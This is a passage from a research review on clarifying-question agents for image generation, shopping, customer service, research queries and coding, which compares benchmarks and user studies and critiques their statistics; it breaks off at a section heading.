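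The pictures improved only slightly. Their similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 during a conversation with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one. In the simulations, the assistant started from a request with known gaps, and in half of the conditions that allowed questions, the user answered every one. The human users' first prompts had a median length of 74 words, which left less to ask about. Training on simulated users also helped with real people, but the simulated gains poorly predicted the size of the benefit.

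### Choosing among pictures

An agent can also learn what a user wants by showing pictures and watching which one they choose. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz et al., 2025) introduces PASTA, a Google system that does this. A language model expands a prompt such as "A white cat" into many versions, and PASTA selects four and shows the user a picture of each. The user picks the one closest to what they want, and that choice influences the next four. If the user keeps choosing the more fantastical and colourful cats, PASTA shows more like them without asking about style.

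In *A collaborative approach to image generation*, Tennenholtz and Boutilier (2025) describe how their group trained an image-generation agent. The group collected over 7,000 interactions with human raters and used them to build a simulated user that predicts how much a person will like a set of pictures and which set they will choose. The simulator also sorts people by taste, such as those who tend to prefer animals or food. It generated over 30,000 more interactions.

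Raters preferred PASTA's final pictures to the baseline's 85% of the time. The baseline used the same two models, Gemini Flash and the image model Stable Diffusion XL, without the extra training. The figure therefore measures what PASTA learned about people's preferences, not whether choosing among pictures works better than answering questions.

PASTA beat the baseline only when the group trained it on both simulated and real interactions. M R and colleagues trained entirely on simulated users and still improved results with people. The difference may lie in what the simulator has to imitate. Looking up the colour of a car in a caption is much easier than predicting which of several pictures someone will find more appealing.

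Choosing among pictures is easy for the user but gives the agent little information. One choice out of four carries at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), and the pictures usually differ in several ways, so the agent has to work out which difference mattered. Chen and colleagues object that PASTA's users can't specify an object's attributes and have no remedy if none of the four pictures is right. APPO, a 2026 system, also learns from choices among images. M R and colleagues quote its developers' admission that it has difficulty recovering a key element missing from the prompt, such as the main object, because there are too many possibilities to search. If the user of the rabbit prompt wanted a red bow tie, they might have to wait a long time for one to appear by chance, but they could mention it in answer to an open question.

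The closest comparison between questions and drafts is a user study of APE. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues gave 128 people up to 15 minutes for a design task, such as a logo or a dream interior. Half used APE. The others wrote a prompt, looked at the picture and revised the prompt as often as they liked. APE's users rated the match between their idea and the result at 21.84 out of 28, 19.8% higher than the others' 18.23. Workload did not differ significantly on any of six scales, including mental demand and frustration.

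The study compares questions plus drafts with drafts alone, so it doesn't test questions on their own. On average, each APE user answered between ten and eleven questions and asked for a new picture between five and six times. APE's questions also contain pictures, which show the user what the image model will do with each option. Questions in words alone wouldn't show this, but they would take less computation. With 15 rounds and five options per question, as in the simulated tests, APE could generate 75 sample pictures for one request.

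The people who used APE rated only 53% of its questions as useful, and some wished they could skip a question or go back. They were still more satisfied than the people who rewrote prompts. The benefit may be largest for beginners. Among people who rewrote prompts, those who used image generators at least weekly gave an average score of 19.73, and everyone else gave 17.56. APE's users gave about 21.8 regardless of experience. However, the study had only 35 frequent users, and the difference in benefit was not statistically significant.

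## Human ratings and a user survey

Hahn and colleagues also had people judge their agents in three rating tasks and a survey. The raters read conversations between the agents and the simulated user, and the survey respondents looked at pictures of the proposed features, so none of them answered an agent's questions. After an internal review, Hahn and colleagues kept participants away from the image generator because it might have shown them biased or offensive images.

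### Faults in the questions

In the first task, raters imagined that they wanted the target picture and reviewed a conversation one question at a time. They marked any fault, such as a question being unclear, irrelevant, too long, or unlikely to bring in anything new. They reviewed about 8,000 questions from each agent and found faults in at most 14% of them, or about two in a 15-question conversation.

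Ag1, the formula-based agent, tended to ask questions that gained no new information. In one conversation it asked whether there was a cake in the picture, although the user's prompt had mentioned the cake. Ag2, which reads the graph, and Ag3, which does not, tended to ask overly long questions. For example, Ag3 asked in a single question whether a cake was on a plate or a stand, what colour it was and what shape it was.

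That is three questions in one turn, and fifteen such turns probably take a user more work than fifteen of Ag1's. The raters could notice long questions, but they didn't have to answer any of them.

### Pictures and conversations

For the second task, raters judged how well about 1,500 pictures matched the prompt and conversation used to generate them. For every agent, they rated more than 96% of the pictures "very close" or "fairly close", the top two of five grades. "Fairly close" allows for some differences.

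This is good evidence that the agents merged the answers into a usable prompt and that Imagen 3 mostly drew what the prompt described. It is weak evidence about the quality of the questions, because an agent that asked only about the clouds could get a perfect score if the image showed the clouds correctly.

### Which picture came first

In the third task, raters saw the target and four unlabelled pictures in random order, one from each agent and one that Imagen 3 generated from the short prompt alone. They ranked the four by how closely they matched the target, in content and in aesthetics. Hahn and colleagues report about 550 sets in total, but their breakdown adds up to 521: 250 from COCO, 250 from ImageInWords and 21 from DesignBench. Three people rated each set.

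The table shows how often each picture came first. The "any agent" column is 100% minus the share for the picture made without questions.

| Dataset and criterion | No questions | Ag1 | Ag2 | Ag3 | Any agent | Margin over 75% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, content | 18.4% | 20.3% | 31.6% | 29.7% | 81.6% | 6.6 |
| ImageInWords, content | 21.5% | 23.5% | 30.7% | 24.4% | 78.5% | 3.5 |
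| DesignBench, content | 12.7% | 19.0% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 87.3% | 12.3 |
| COCO, aesthetics | 10.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 51.1% | 89.7% | 14.7 |
| ImageInWords, aesthetics | 15.6% | 20.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 9.4 |
| DesignBench, aesthetics | 3.2% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 63.5% | 96.8% | 21.8 |

Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred the agents' pictures to the standard generator's in more than 80% of cases. Three of the four pictures came from agents, so raters choosing at random would have put an agent's picture first 75% of the time, rather than the 50% expected in a comparison of two pictures. The last column shows the margin over 75%.

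The margins for aesthetics are convincing, especially on DesignBench. The margins for content are much smaller, and on ImageInWords the share falls short of the claimed 80%. With 750 independent ratings, a share of 75% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a margin of 3.5 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. However, three people rated each set. If they always agreed, there would be only 250 independent ratings and the standard error would be 2.7 points, so chance could much more easily explain the margin.

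A fairer test would count how often raters ranked each agent's picture above the standard one. Their full rankings include this information, but Hahn and colleagues published only the first-place results.

The content rankings also differ from the automatic scores, which were highest for Ag3 on all three datasets. Raters put Ag2 first more often on COCO, by about 14 of 750 ratings, and on ImageInWords, by about 47 ratings. They put Ag3 first more often on DesignBench, by three of 63. Only the ImageInWords gap is large enough to take seriously.

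Ag3 led everywhere on aesthetics. It may collect more details of style and background, which would help both its VQAScore and its aesthetic ranking even if it learns no more than Ag2 about the main objects. The human ratings therefore slightly weaken the case against the graph, because an agent that reads it can do about as well, and perhaps better, on what is in the picture, though not on how the picture looks.

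### What regular users expected

The survey covered 143 adults in North America who used image generators at least once a month. About 65% used them at least weekly. Hahn and colleagues asked participants how often four frustrations occurred in their current work.

| Frustration | Frequent or very frequent | Occasional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rewordings of the prompt | 55.3% | 28.0% | 83.3% |
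| Different results from one attempt to the next | 31.5% | 39.9% | 71.4% |
| Misread relations between things in the prompt | 26.6% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| Wrong assumptions about missing details | 30.1% | 39.2% | 69.3% |

Clarifying questions most directly address the problem in the last row. Hahn and colleagues give its total as 60% in their text, which seems to be a mistake, since the figures in their table add up to 69%. Rewording was the only frustration that most people experienced frequently. Questions would help with it only if answering them took less effort than rewording.

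The respondents then rated three features that might help: clarifying questions, a graph of the entities and their attributes, and a graph of the relations.

| Feature | Unlikely or very unlikely to help | Could help | Likely or very likely to help | Would be valuable very soon or immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 9.1% | 31.5% | 59.5% | 57.7% |
| Entity graph | 11.9% | 35.0% | 53.2% | 49.6% |
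| Relation graph | 14.0% | 37.1% | 49.0% | 41.8% |

Hahn and colleagues add up the "could help" and "likely" answers, which gives 91% for questions, 88% for the entity graph and 86% for the relation graph. But "could help" is weak praise, and it was the middle option of five. Counting it makes three of the five options favourable, so random answers would score 60%. Without "could help", about six in ten respondents favoured the questions and about half favoured each graph.

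The abstract overstates the results in the table. It says that at least 90% of participants "found these agents and their belief graphs helpful", as does the version that Hahn and colleagues published at ICML in 2025, but only the clarifying questions reached 90%. The introduction gives a more accurate figure of about 85% for the graphs. The word "found" is also wrong, because respondents had seen only a description and a picture of each feature. They were predicting that it would help, without knowing how many questions they would have to answer.

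Logs from a working system offer a partial check on those predictions. APE, the image assistant built by Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, asks questions and also lists the user's requirements in a panel that the user can edit. Its 64 users added or changed a requirement 156 times, an average of between two and three times each. These edits made up 13% of their actions and were far fewer than the questions they answered. Users typed their own answer to only 31 questions, and 46 users never typed one.

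People therefore mostly let the system lead, which suggests that an editable graph would supplement questions rather than replace them. The panel can still be useful, since a single correction can fix a picture, and a list of settled requirements differs from a graph of guesses with percentages.

### People who answered questions live

Few studies have had people answer an agent's clarifying questions live, and some of those are very small. In *CLARA: A Cognitively-Driven Clarification Framework for Grounding Ambiguous Requests* (*CLARA*, 2026), six people rated pictures of a tidied desk, floor and kitchen. They rated Gemini 2.0, which did not ask for clarification, lower on intent and satisfaction, but six people are too few to put much weight on this result.

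*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025) reports on 20 people who each held 30 conversations with an image assistant. They felt best understood at around the third round. They most often needed four rounds to be satisfied, but this was the case in only 21.1% of conversations. They all used the same assistant, so the figures show when people stopped but not how much the questions helped.

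The strongest live evidence on image generation comes from a preregistered study in which M R and colleagues had people recreate photographs. In the middle half of the 456 rounds, people answered between one and five questions out of a possible 15. The trained assistant had a significant advantage on every measure of similarity when people gave three to five answers, but on none when they gave one or zero.

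People gave fewer answers to the trained assistant, which could mean that they were satisfied or that they had given up. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) warns that turn counts are ambiguous in this way and recommends reading them together with the success rate. In M R and colleagues' study, the pictures improved as the answers became fewer, so giving up is the less likely explanation. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough and continue while something important is missing. If so, a user's patience depends partly on how useful the questions seem.

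Their study measured effort in answers, words and seconds, but not how tiring the exchange felt. It also gave everyone a fixed target picture, but real users can change their minds, which would make their earlier answers misleading. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a study of models that help users discover what they want, checked 75 live conversations for such changes and found a genuine reversal in only four. Keeping old answers in a merged prompt therefore seems reasonable for most conversations.

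*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents' questions in programming. In the study, 33 people completed 300 sessions, each with one of three agents. One agent, PPP-36B, had learned from simulated users to ask questions that are easy to answer. The table compares it with its base model and GPT-5.

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Seed-OSS-36B) | 3.45 | 70% |
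| PPP-36B | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

PPP-36B asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants considered the amount of questioning about right in 79% of cases. It resolved barely more problems than its starting model and far fewer than GPT-5, yet received almost the same rating as GPT-5. People evidently valued the interaction for its own sake, and the agent's training to follow their preferences may also explain part of its higher rating.

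The questions took more effort to answer than expected from training. Hard-to-answer questions stayed rare in simulation, but with real people, PPP-36B asked more of them than the other agents did, and participants noticed. Some complained of generic or excessive questions, and of an agent that kept repeating its questions when they didn't have the details it asked for.

### Satisfaction and unnoticed mistakes

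Users may be satisfied with a result because they missed what is wrong with it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half answered none. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person received broke a stated requirement.

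| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

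All of these differences were statistically significant. Only 17% of the people who answered the questions agreed that answering them took extra effort. People in this group also spent about 46 seconds less on the recommendation once it arrived, but Zheng and colleagues did not include the time spent answering questions, so the net saving is unknown.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just stated. Requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. With questions, people accepted both correct and faulty recommendations more often, but they remained about as good at telling them apart. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 with them.

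The risk was greatest on the topics the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend a suitable one that would arrive a week after the deadline. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault like this and named the fault in 23% of cases. When the fault concerned a topic the assistant had not raised, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37% of cases.

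Zheng and colleagues think that answering a question may make the whole topic feel settled to the user, but users may also scrutinize a paragraph less when it matches their stated taste. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. They propose that an assistant run extra checks on the parts of its answer that draw on the user's replies, since the user is least likely to check those.

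## Tests of explicit belief structures outside image generation

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) adapted the belief graph to online shopping and customer service. On all three of their tasks, the belief-graph agent scored lower than an agent that simply asked when it was unsure. On the shopping task, it also scored lower than an agent that never asked.

### How Drift-Bench++ works

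Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Drift-Bench++, uses tasks whose results a program can check. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated store and buys a product. In the Retail and Airline parts of τ²-bench, it handles customer service requests to change orders or reservations. They turned each task into a list of requirements. One shopper, for example, wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. The store has 14 valid purchases for this request.

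A language model then rewrites the request so that it no longer conveys every requirement correctly. For example, changing "under $20" to "options that fit my budget" makes the price limit a hidden requirement, so 25 purchases fit the request but only 14 satisfy the shopper. Missing details are one of 11 kinds of fault in the benchmark. A request can also contain a wrong value, a false assumption, an irrelevant demand or an ambiguous phrase.

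The simulated user has a patience budget of 10 points. A question uses 2 points and a rejected proposal uses 4, while browsing the store or looking up an order uses none. When the points run out, the agent must submit its best guess. The agent therefore gets three attempts at a purchase if it asks no more than one question, two attempts if it asks two or three, and one if it asks four or five.

The user may also change their mind without saying so. In the main tests, this has a probability of 60% and can happen from the first exchange onwards. A question can also prompt the user to reconsider. The shopper might add a requirement for faux fur, drop the size, switch from black to grey, or want different jeans altogether. Later answers reflect the new wish, and the benchmark judges the purchase against it.

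In one example, a user wanted natural hair extensions for under $120. When the agent asked about colour and budget, the user answered but didn't mention a new wish for quality materials. The first attempt to buy failed because the agent was on the wrong page. Before the second attempt, the user dropped both the new wish and the requirement for natural hair without telling the agent, then accepted the purchase.

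Four of the benchmark's measures matter most here:

- Success is the average score of the final submission. WebShop gives partial credit, and τ²-bench does not.
- Aim is the share of questions that concern a requirement the agent has yet to discover.
- Recovery is the share of episodes with hidden requirements in which the agent learns all of them before its final submission.
- Staleness covers failed episodes in which the user's change of mind altered the right answer. It is the share of them in which the final submission would have satisfied the user's previous wish.

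### The belief graph's results

All the agents in the table use the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. SAGE keeps probabilities for the parameters of software tools, BED-LLM maximises information gain, and Calibrate-Then-Act gives the model estimates of its own uncertainty. The figures are percentages, and those after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

| Agent | WebShop success | WebShop Aim | WebShop Recovery | WebShop Staleness | Retail success | Airline success |
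|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 ± 0.8 | – | – | 9.7 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 46.6 ± 3.8 |
| Plain asking | 54.8 ± 0.7 | 35.7 | 33.9 | 8.4 | 67.6 ± 1.9 | 55.3 ± 4.5 |
| Belief graph | 45.6 ± 0.9 | 29.2 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 62.3 ± 1.8 | 51.1 ± 6.2 |
| SAGE | 54.8 ± 0.6 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 8.0 | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 58.2 ± 5.4 |
| BED-LLM | 56.0 ± 0.2 | 34.9 | 48.5 | 7.8 | 70.2 ± 2.7 | 59.0 ± 4.8 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 53.2 ± 0.5 | 31.3 | 48.1 | 7.9 | 65.8 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 3.2 |

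On Retail, the belief graph agent scored 12 points higher than the agent that never asked, and the plain asking agent scored 18 points higher than that same baseline. The Airline results vary too much between runs to rank the agents that ask. On WebShop, the belief graph agent scored 7 points lower than the agent that never asked, a gap far larger than the variation between runs.

Fewer than three in ten of its WebShop questions concerned a hidden requirement, and it learned all the hidden requirements in only 14% of episodes. It still used about 7 of its 10 patience points on average, through questions, rejected purchases or both.

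In WebShop episodes with hidden requirements, the belief graph agent scored lower than plain asking and BED-LLM when the agents did not recover all the requirements. Successes without full recovery added 35.5 points to its average score across the episodes with hidden requirements, more than for any other agent, but it also had the most episodes without full recovery. Dividing the 35.5 points by the share of such episodes gives an average score of 41% in them, compared with 47% for plain asking and 50% for BED-LLM.

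Its low staleness is probably also a side effect of failure, because a submission can match the user's old wish only if the agent understood that wish. Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent that never asks with five different language models on WebShop. The two models with the lowest success (42.6% and 43.5%) had the lowest staleness (5.7% and 5.5%), and the two with the highest success (51.0% and 52.5%) had the highest staleness (10.1% and 9.7%).

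Better questions alone might not have closed the gap. Even when the belief graph agent learned every hidden requirement, its average score was only about 38%, compared with 57% for plain asking. Those episodes may have been unusually hard, but the figures suggest that the agent also had trouble using what it had learned.

### Possible reasons for the low scores

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the low WebShop score, and they describe their adaptation in only one short paragraph. The paper prints agent prompts, but not the one for the belief graph. The agent divides the user's possible intent into connected components, tracks the uncertainty and relevance of each, and asks about the one that should matter most to the decision. This most resembles Ag1, the formula-based agent, which was the weakest of the three prototypes in the image experiments. An adaptation of Ag2 might have done better,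 since its language model uses the dialogue as well as the graph.

The setting also differs from the image experiments, where a question about almost any visible detail gets a useful answer. A WebShop user has only a short list of requirements, and if the agent asks about anything else, it uses 2 points of patience and learns nothing. A long list of plausible attributes is a disadvantage if the agent can't tell which ones the user cares about.

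The graph may also have added little because the instructions given to all the agents on WebShop already list the three kinds of detail in a complete request: product features, options such as size or colour, and a maximum price. An image agent has to work out such a list for itself.

Another likely problem is that the original rules treat whatever the user has said as settled. If a shopper asked for grey jeans by mistake, Ag1 would never ask about the colour. It would also not return to a question the user had answered, even if the user had since changed their mind without saying so. The description of the adapted version does not make clear whether it kept these rules.

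The Retail results fit this explanation. The belief graph agent learned all the hidden requirements about as often as plain asking did, in 41% of episodes compared with 42%. But when a change of mind altered the right answer, it succeeded in 46% of those episodes, compared with 56% for plain asking. This difference would account for its whole deficit if a little over half the episodes included such a change, which is plausible given the 60% chance. On WebShop, the deficit was about as large with or without a change of mind, so it must have another cause.

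The test is therefore weak evidence about how well a graph designed for shopping could work. But its result matches the one from image generation, where a language model that asked questions without a graph did better than the agents that used one.

Some other forms of explicit belief did well in the same test. BED-LLM, which keeps a set of complete interpretations of the request, scored slightly higher than plain asking on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues also built an agent that keeps a written record, without probabilities, of which requirements are settled, which are open and which later information has superseded. It scored 56.3% on WebShop, 69.2% on Retail and 57.7% on Airline. On WebShop, 46% of its questions concerned a hidden requirement, the highest share for any agent with this language model. It beat plain asking by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, but it beat the belief graph on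 WebShop by almost 11 points.

Drift-Bench++ can't show whether probabilities help or whether any organised record would do, because the agents it compares differ in much more than their use of probabilities. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which keeps exact probabilities outside the language model, includes a belief written in ordinary words as a baseline to test this.

On Retail, the simulated user's behavior also mattered more than the choice of method. All the results in the table come from tests with a "rational" user, who reveals one requirement per answer and rarely volunteers another. The belief graph was tested only with this user. Plain asking succeeded in 67.6% of Retail episodes with the rational user, 41.3% with an evasive one, and 77.3% with one who volunteered more and had more patience. On WebShop and Airline, its success rate varied by only 8 to 10 points across user types.

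### Finding one person among 200

Explicit tracking did much better in the people-search task from *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*. The agent gets an incomplete description of one of 200 people, such as a manager at level L2, and has five or six turns to find that person. It can ask for a missing attribute, look at a candidate's profile, or reject the candidate and try another.

The table compares four ways of choosing the next action. The first tries candidates without asking any questions. In the second, Granite 4 Micro, a small language model from IBM, chooses the action on its own. In the third, the same model gets advice on when to ask. The fourth is a program that counts the remaining candidates and applies a fixed rule. Each figure is the success rate over 20 runs.

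| Situation | Never asks | Model decides | Model with advice | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person fits the description | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 people fit | 45% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Two fit, and the first try is wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten fit, and the first try is wrong | 65% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 fit, and a wrong try also rules out another person | 60% | 35% | 35% | 100% |

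The program succeeded every time, but the model with advice matched it in three situations and failed only once in a fourth. The evidence for explicit tracking therefore comes almost entirely from the last row.

According to the paper, the result in that row arose because a wrong try reduced the number of candidates, and the program had the new number but the language model's prompt did not include it. If so, adding that number to the prompt might have removed much of the difference between the two.

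The program may have won simply because its rule made it ask questions, whether or not it also kept better track of the candidates. By the paper's own counts, in the last situation the program asked an average of two questions per run, enough to fill in the description's two missing attributes, and never went back to try another candidate. The model asked 0.05 questions per run without advice and 0.20 with it, and looked at about four wrong people per run.

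The written advice was also looser than the program's rule. The advice was that asking first is "usually safer" when there are many candidates, whereas the program normally asks while more than two candidates remain, unless only one attribute is missing. A prompt with the exact rule would have been a closer comparison.

The task suits explicit tracking unusually well. Each person has five attributes with four known values each, and the program has the full list of people. The answers are always true, the target never changes, and each answer removes exactly the people who don't match. The last situation was so rare in the random data that the experiment needed ten specially designed people to produce it. The only rule of thumb in the calculation is that the program rates a candidate as less likely if their remaining attributes are uncommon among the others. This worked because the wrong candidates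 in the test had uncommon attributes.

A second task in the same paper is closer to ordinary requests. The agent needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees to book a meeting. A language model marks which of these the user has given, and a fixed rule makes the agent ask about the rest. This is essentially the hand-written slot design of older dialogue systems, with a language model to read the answers. The agent succeeded in all 80 runs with Granite. When the same model decided whether to ask, the success rate fell to 75% with two details missing, 60% with three and 10% with four.

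The explicit record also made a fault easy to fix. With Llama 3, another small model, the agent succeeded in only 75% of runs when one detail was missing. The logs showed that the model correctly marked the duration as missing but then asked about the date and time. With an instruction in the prompt to ask only about the missing detail, success rose to 100%.

A third experiment, on document search, shows why a fixed rule can help even when the model's judgment is sound. The agent had to decide whether the documents it had found contained the answer to a question. On 50 questions that needed another search, the model succeeded 14% of the time when it chose its own action. In 64% of its failures, it stated that the answer was missing but stopped anyway. When the model's judgment was converted to a number and a rule determined whether to continue, success rose to 88%. Su and Cardie found a similar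 gap between recognising an ambiguous question and asking about it.

### Graphs that write training dialogues

A graph can also be useful outside the agent. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses one to score clarifying questions. Two other projects use graphs to write training dialogues for research assistants, which do not need the graphs after training.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user before a deep research agent starts work. They began with 50 research tasks and removed explicit constraints from each request. They also picked out the report-grading criteria that depend on the user's preferences, such as which perspective to focus on. The removed constraints and these preferences became the user's hidden intents.

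The graph arranges questions about those intents in order. Each question has several possible answers, and a link between two questions means that the second makes sense only once the user has answered the first. Luo and colleagues turned the 50 tasks into 371 conversations with 2,347 turns by following different routes through the graph and choosing different answers. They trained one version of the model on these conversations and had it question a simulated user, which produced a second set. They then trained the original Qwen model on both sets to make the final version, penalising repeated and irrelevant questions.

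On 50 other tasks, 36.4% of the trained model's questions matched a hidden intent, and its questions covered 27.5% of all the intents. (The paper's definitions swap these two measures, but its analysis uses them as described here.) The best competing system scored 21.1% and 18.5%. The clarifying questions built into OpenAI's research agent scored 11.3% and 7.0%.

The questions also improved the final reports, raising the overall scores of four research agents by 2.7 to 8.2 points compared with no clarification. The Qwen agent's score rose from 39.4 to 43.7. When Luo and colleagues trained the model without the conversations from the graph, that score was only 39.6, so almost all the benefit disappeared. This comparison does not show whether the order of the questions mattered, because removing those conversations also left far less training data.

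The report scores are also less reliable because the simulated user's hidden intents came partly from the grading criteria, so an agent that discovered them also learned some of what the graders were looking for. A second benchmark, which uses profiles of real users, is less exposed to this problem. The four agents' personalisation scores on it started between 5.3 and 6.6 and rose by 0.4 to 0.8, so the benefit seems real.

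Increasing the number of questions from three to nine raised the share of intents covered from 14.2% to 27.5%, or about 2.2 percentage points per extra question. At 12 questions, coverage was only slightly higher than at nine, and the reports were worse.

Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, provide better evidence about the order of questions. Their system, G-STEER, rewrites a research request to suit a particular user. It can search its stored memories of the user, ask a question, or stop. For training, they built an Intent Elicitation Graph for each request, averaging about nine personal factors. A link between two factors means that settling one can change whether or how to ask about the other.

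In use, G-STEER replaces the graph with a written list. Each entry gives a factor, its purpose, its value if known, and the evidence for it. In one example, a user wanted a plan for building a personal media account. Given only the original request, the research agent searched for advice on YouTube and Instagram. After G-STEER added that the user mainly wanted to post picture carousels on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, the agent searched for that platform's formats and rules.

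The table shows results for 45 requests with simulated users. Coverage is the importance-weighted share of relevant personal factors that appear in the rewritten request. CEP is an earlier clarification method, and the third row is Yoon and Lee's adaptation of IntentRL.

| Method | Coverage | Questions | Memory searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without asking | 33.1% | 0 | 0 |
| CEP | 40.6% | 12.0 | 0 |
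| IntentRL-style | 37.6% | 3.4 | 0 |
| G-STEER | 42.5% | 4.1 | 1.2 |

Compared with rewriting alone, G-STEER gained about 2.3 percentage points of coverage per question and CEP gained 0.6. Some of G-STEER's gain may come from its memory rather than from the questions. But on 12 requests from new users, about whom it had no stored memories, G-STEER still scored 48.9%, compared with 43.3% for the IntentRL-style method. Both methods learned from the same dialogues, so the written list may have helped. The two methods scored almost the same in another ten cases, where both the user and the task were new. These groups are too small to be conclusive.

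To test whether order mattered, Yoon and Lee trained the model on dialogues that covered the same factors in random order. Coverage was 37.4%, no better than the untrained model's 37.6%. The same kind of training on dialogues that followed the graph's order raised coverage to 41.2%. The dialogues therefore seem to have been useful because of the links between questions.

The effect on the reports was smaller. With OpenAI's research agent, the personalisation score was 3.70 for the original request, 4.25 with CEP and 4.35 with G-STEER. The factors again came partly from the grading criteria, so G-STEER's main advantage over CEP is reaching a similar result with a third of the questions.

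### Which tasks suit an explicit structure

In the meeting and people-search tasks, the agent needs to know every item in the structure, which was not true of WebShop's belief graph. A meeting can't be booked without a start time, but most attributes that a language model could list for a pair of jeans don't matter to a given shopper. An explicit structure is most likely to help when the designer knows which details affect the result and can update the record exactly after each answer.

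On Airline requests in Drift-Bench++, the strongest agent's advantage over plain asking was larger when the requests had more faults. This agent combines the written record of requirements with a check before each submission and lessons from earlier episodes. With one fault per request, it learned all the hidden requirements in 40.7% of episodes, compared with 37.3% for plain asking. With four faults, the figures were 44.2% and 25.3%. The record may explain part of the larger advantage, since it is meant to keep track of several open points, but the design doesn't separate its effect from those of the check and the lessons.

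A record also needs a way to discard old information. When Zhang and colleagues ran Retail without users changing their minds, the same agent did no better than plain asking, with 86.4% success against 86.9%. When users did change their minds, it led by 71.4% to 67.6%. An agent that can reread a short conversation gains little from a separate record unless some of what the user said is no longer true.

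## Experiments on how many questions to ask

Asking more questions does not reliably make agents more successful. In tests on coding, tool use and question answering, agents that asked one to three questions per task often did as well as agents that asked more. This fits the findings that REVOIR reduces the number of questions and that image generation results level off after about ten turns. The one clear exception is a set of coding tasks on which only the agent that asked most often gained much from asking.

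### Which missing details matter in coding

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started from 500 real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to check whether an agent's change to the code works. GPT-5 rewrote each issue three times, each time leaving out some kinds of information, such as the error message or the software version. On 700 of these rewrites, a coding agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

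To estimate which kinds of information mattered most, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict success from the information left in the issue, and calculated Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when one piece of information is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose the predicted success rate is 20% with neither the error message nor the version, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the version, and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 22.5 points. By the same calculation, the version's value is 7.5 points.

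In the real data, error information accounted for 34% of the total importance, followed by details of how to write the fix (18%), the software version (16%), steps to reproduce the problem (14%), the expected behaviour (11%) and external references (7%).

This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap and the statistical models may not have predicted much. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that their accuracy was over 80%, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76% of these tasks, so always predicting failure would have been 76% accurate.

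They also argue that people tend to leave out the less important details, but their figures conflict. In the text, 65% of badly underspecified issues lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information. In their table, the two percentages are reversed. If the table is right, people most often omit the most important kind of information, which contradicts their argument.

### Three questions instead of five

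Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B that writes questions before the coding agent starts work. They rewarded questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about the more important kinds of information. The next table gives the results on 250 issues. The last column is the gain over not asking, divided by the number of questions.

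| Who asks | Tasks solved | Average questions | Gain per question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 performed about equally well, with scores equivalent to 92 and 89 solved tasks, but they asked different numbers of questions. Both recovered most of the performance lost to missing information, about 75% with CLARITI and 69% with GPT-5.

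Errors were the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For an issue about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions, which few people who report a bug could answer, was whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program adds internally.

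The agent sent the user all its questions in one message, so it couldn't use one answer to choose the next question. An agent that asked one question at a time might need fewer.

### Why extra questions can hurt

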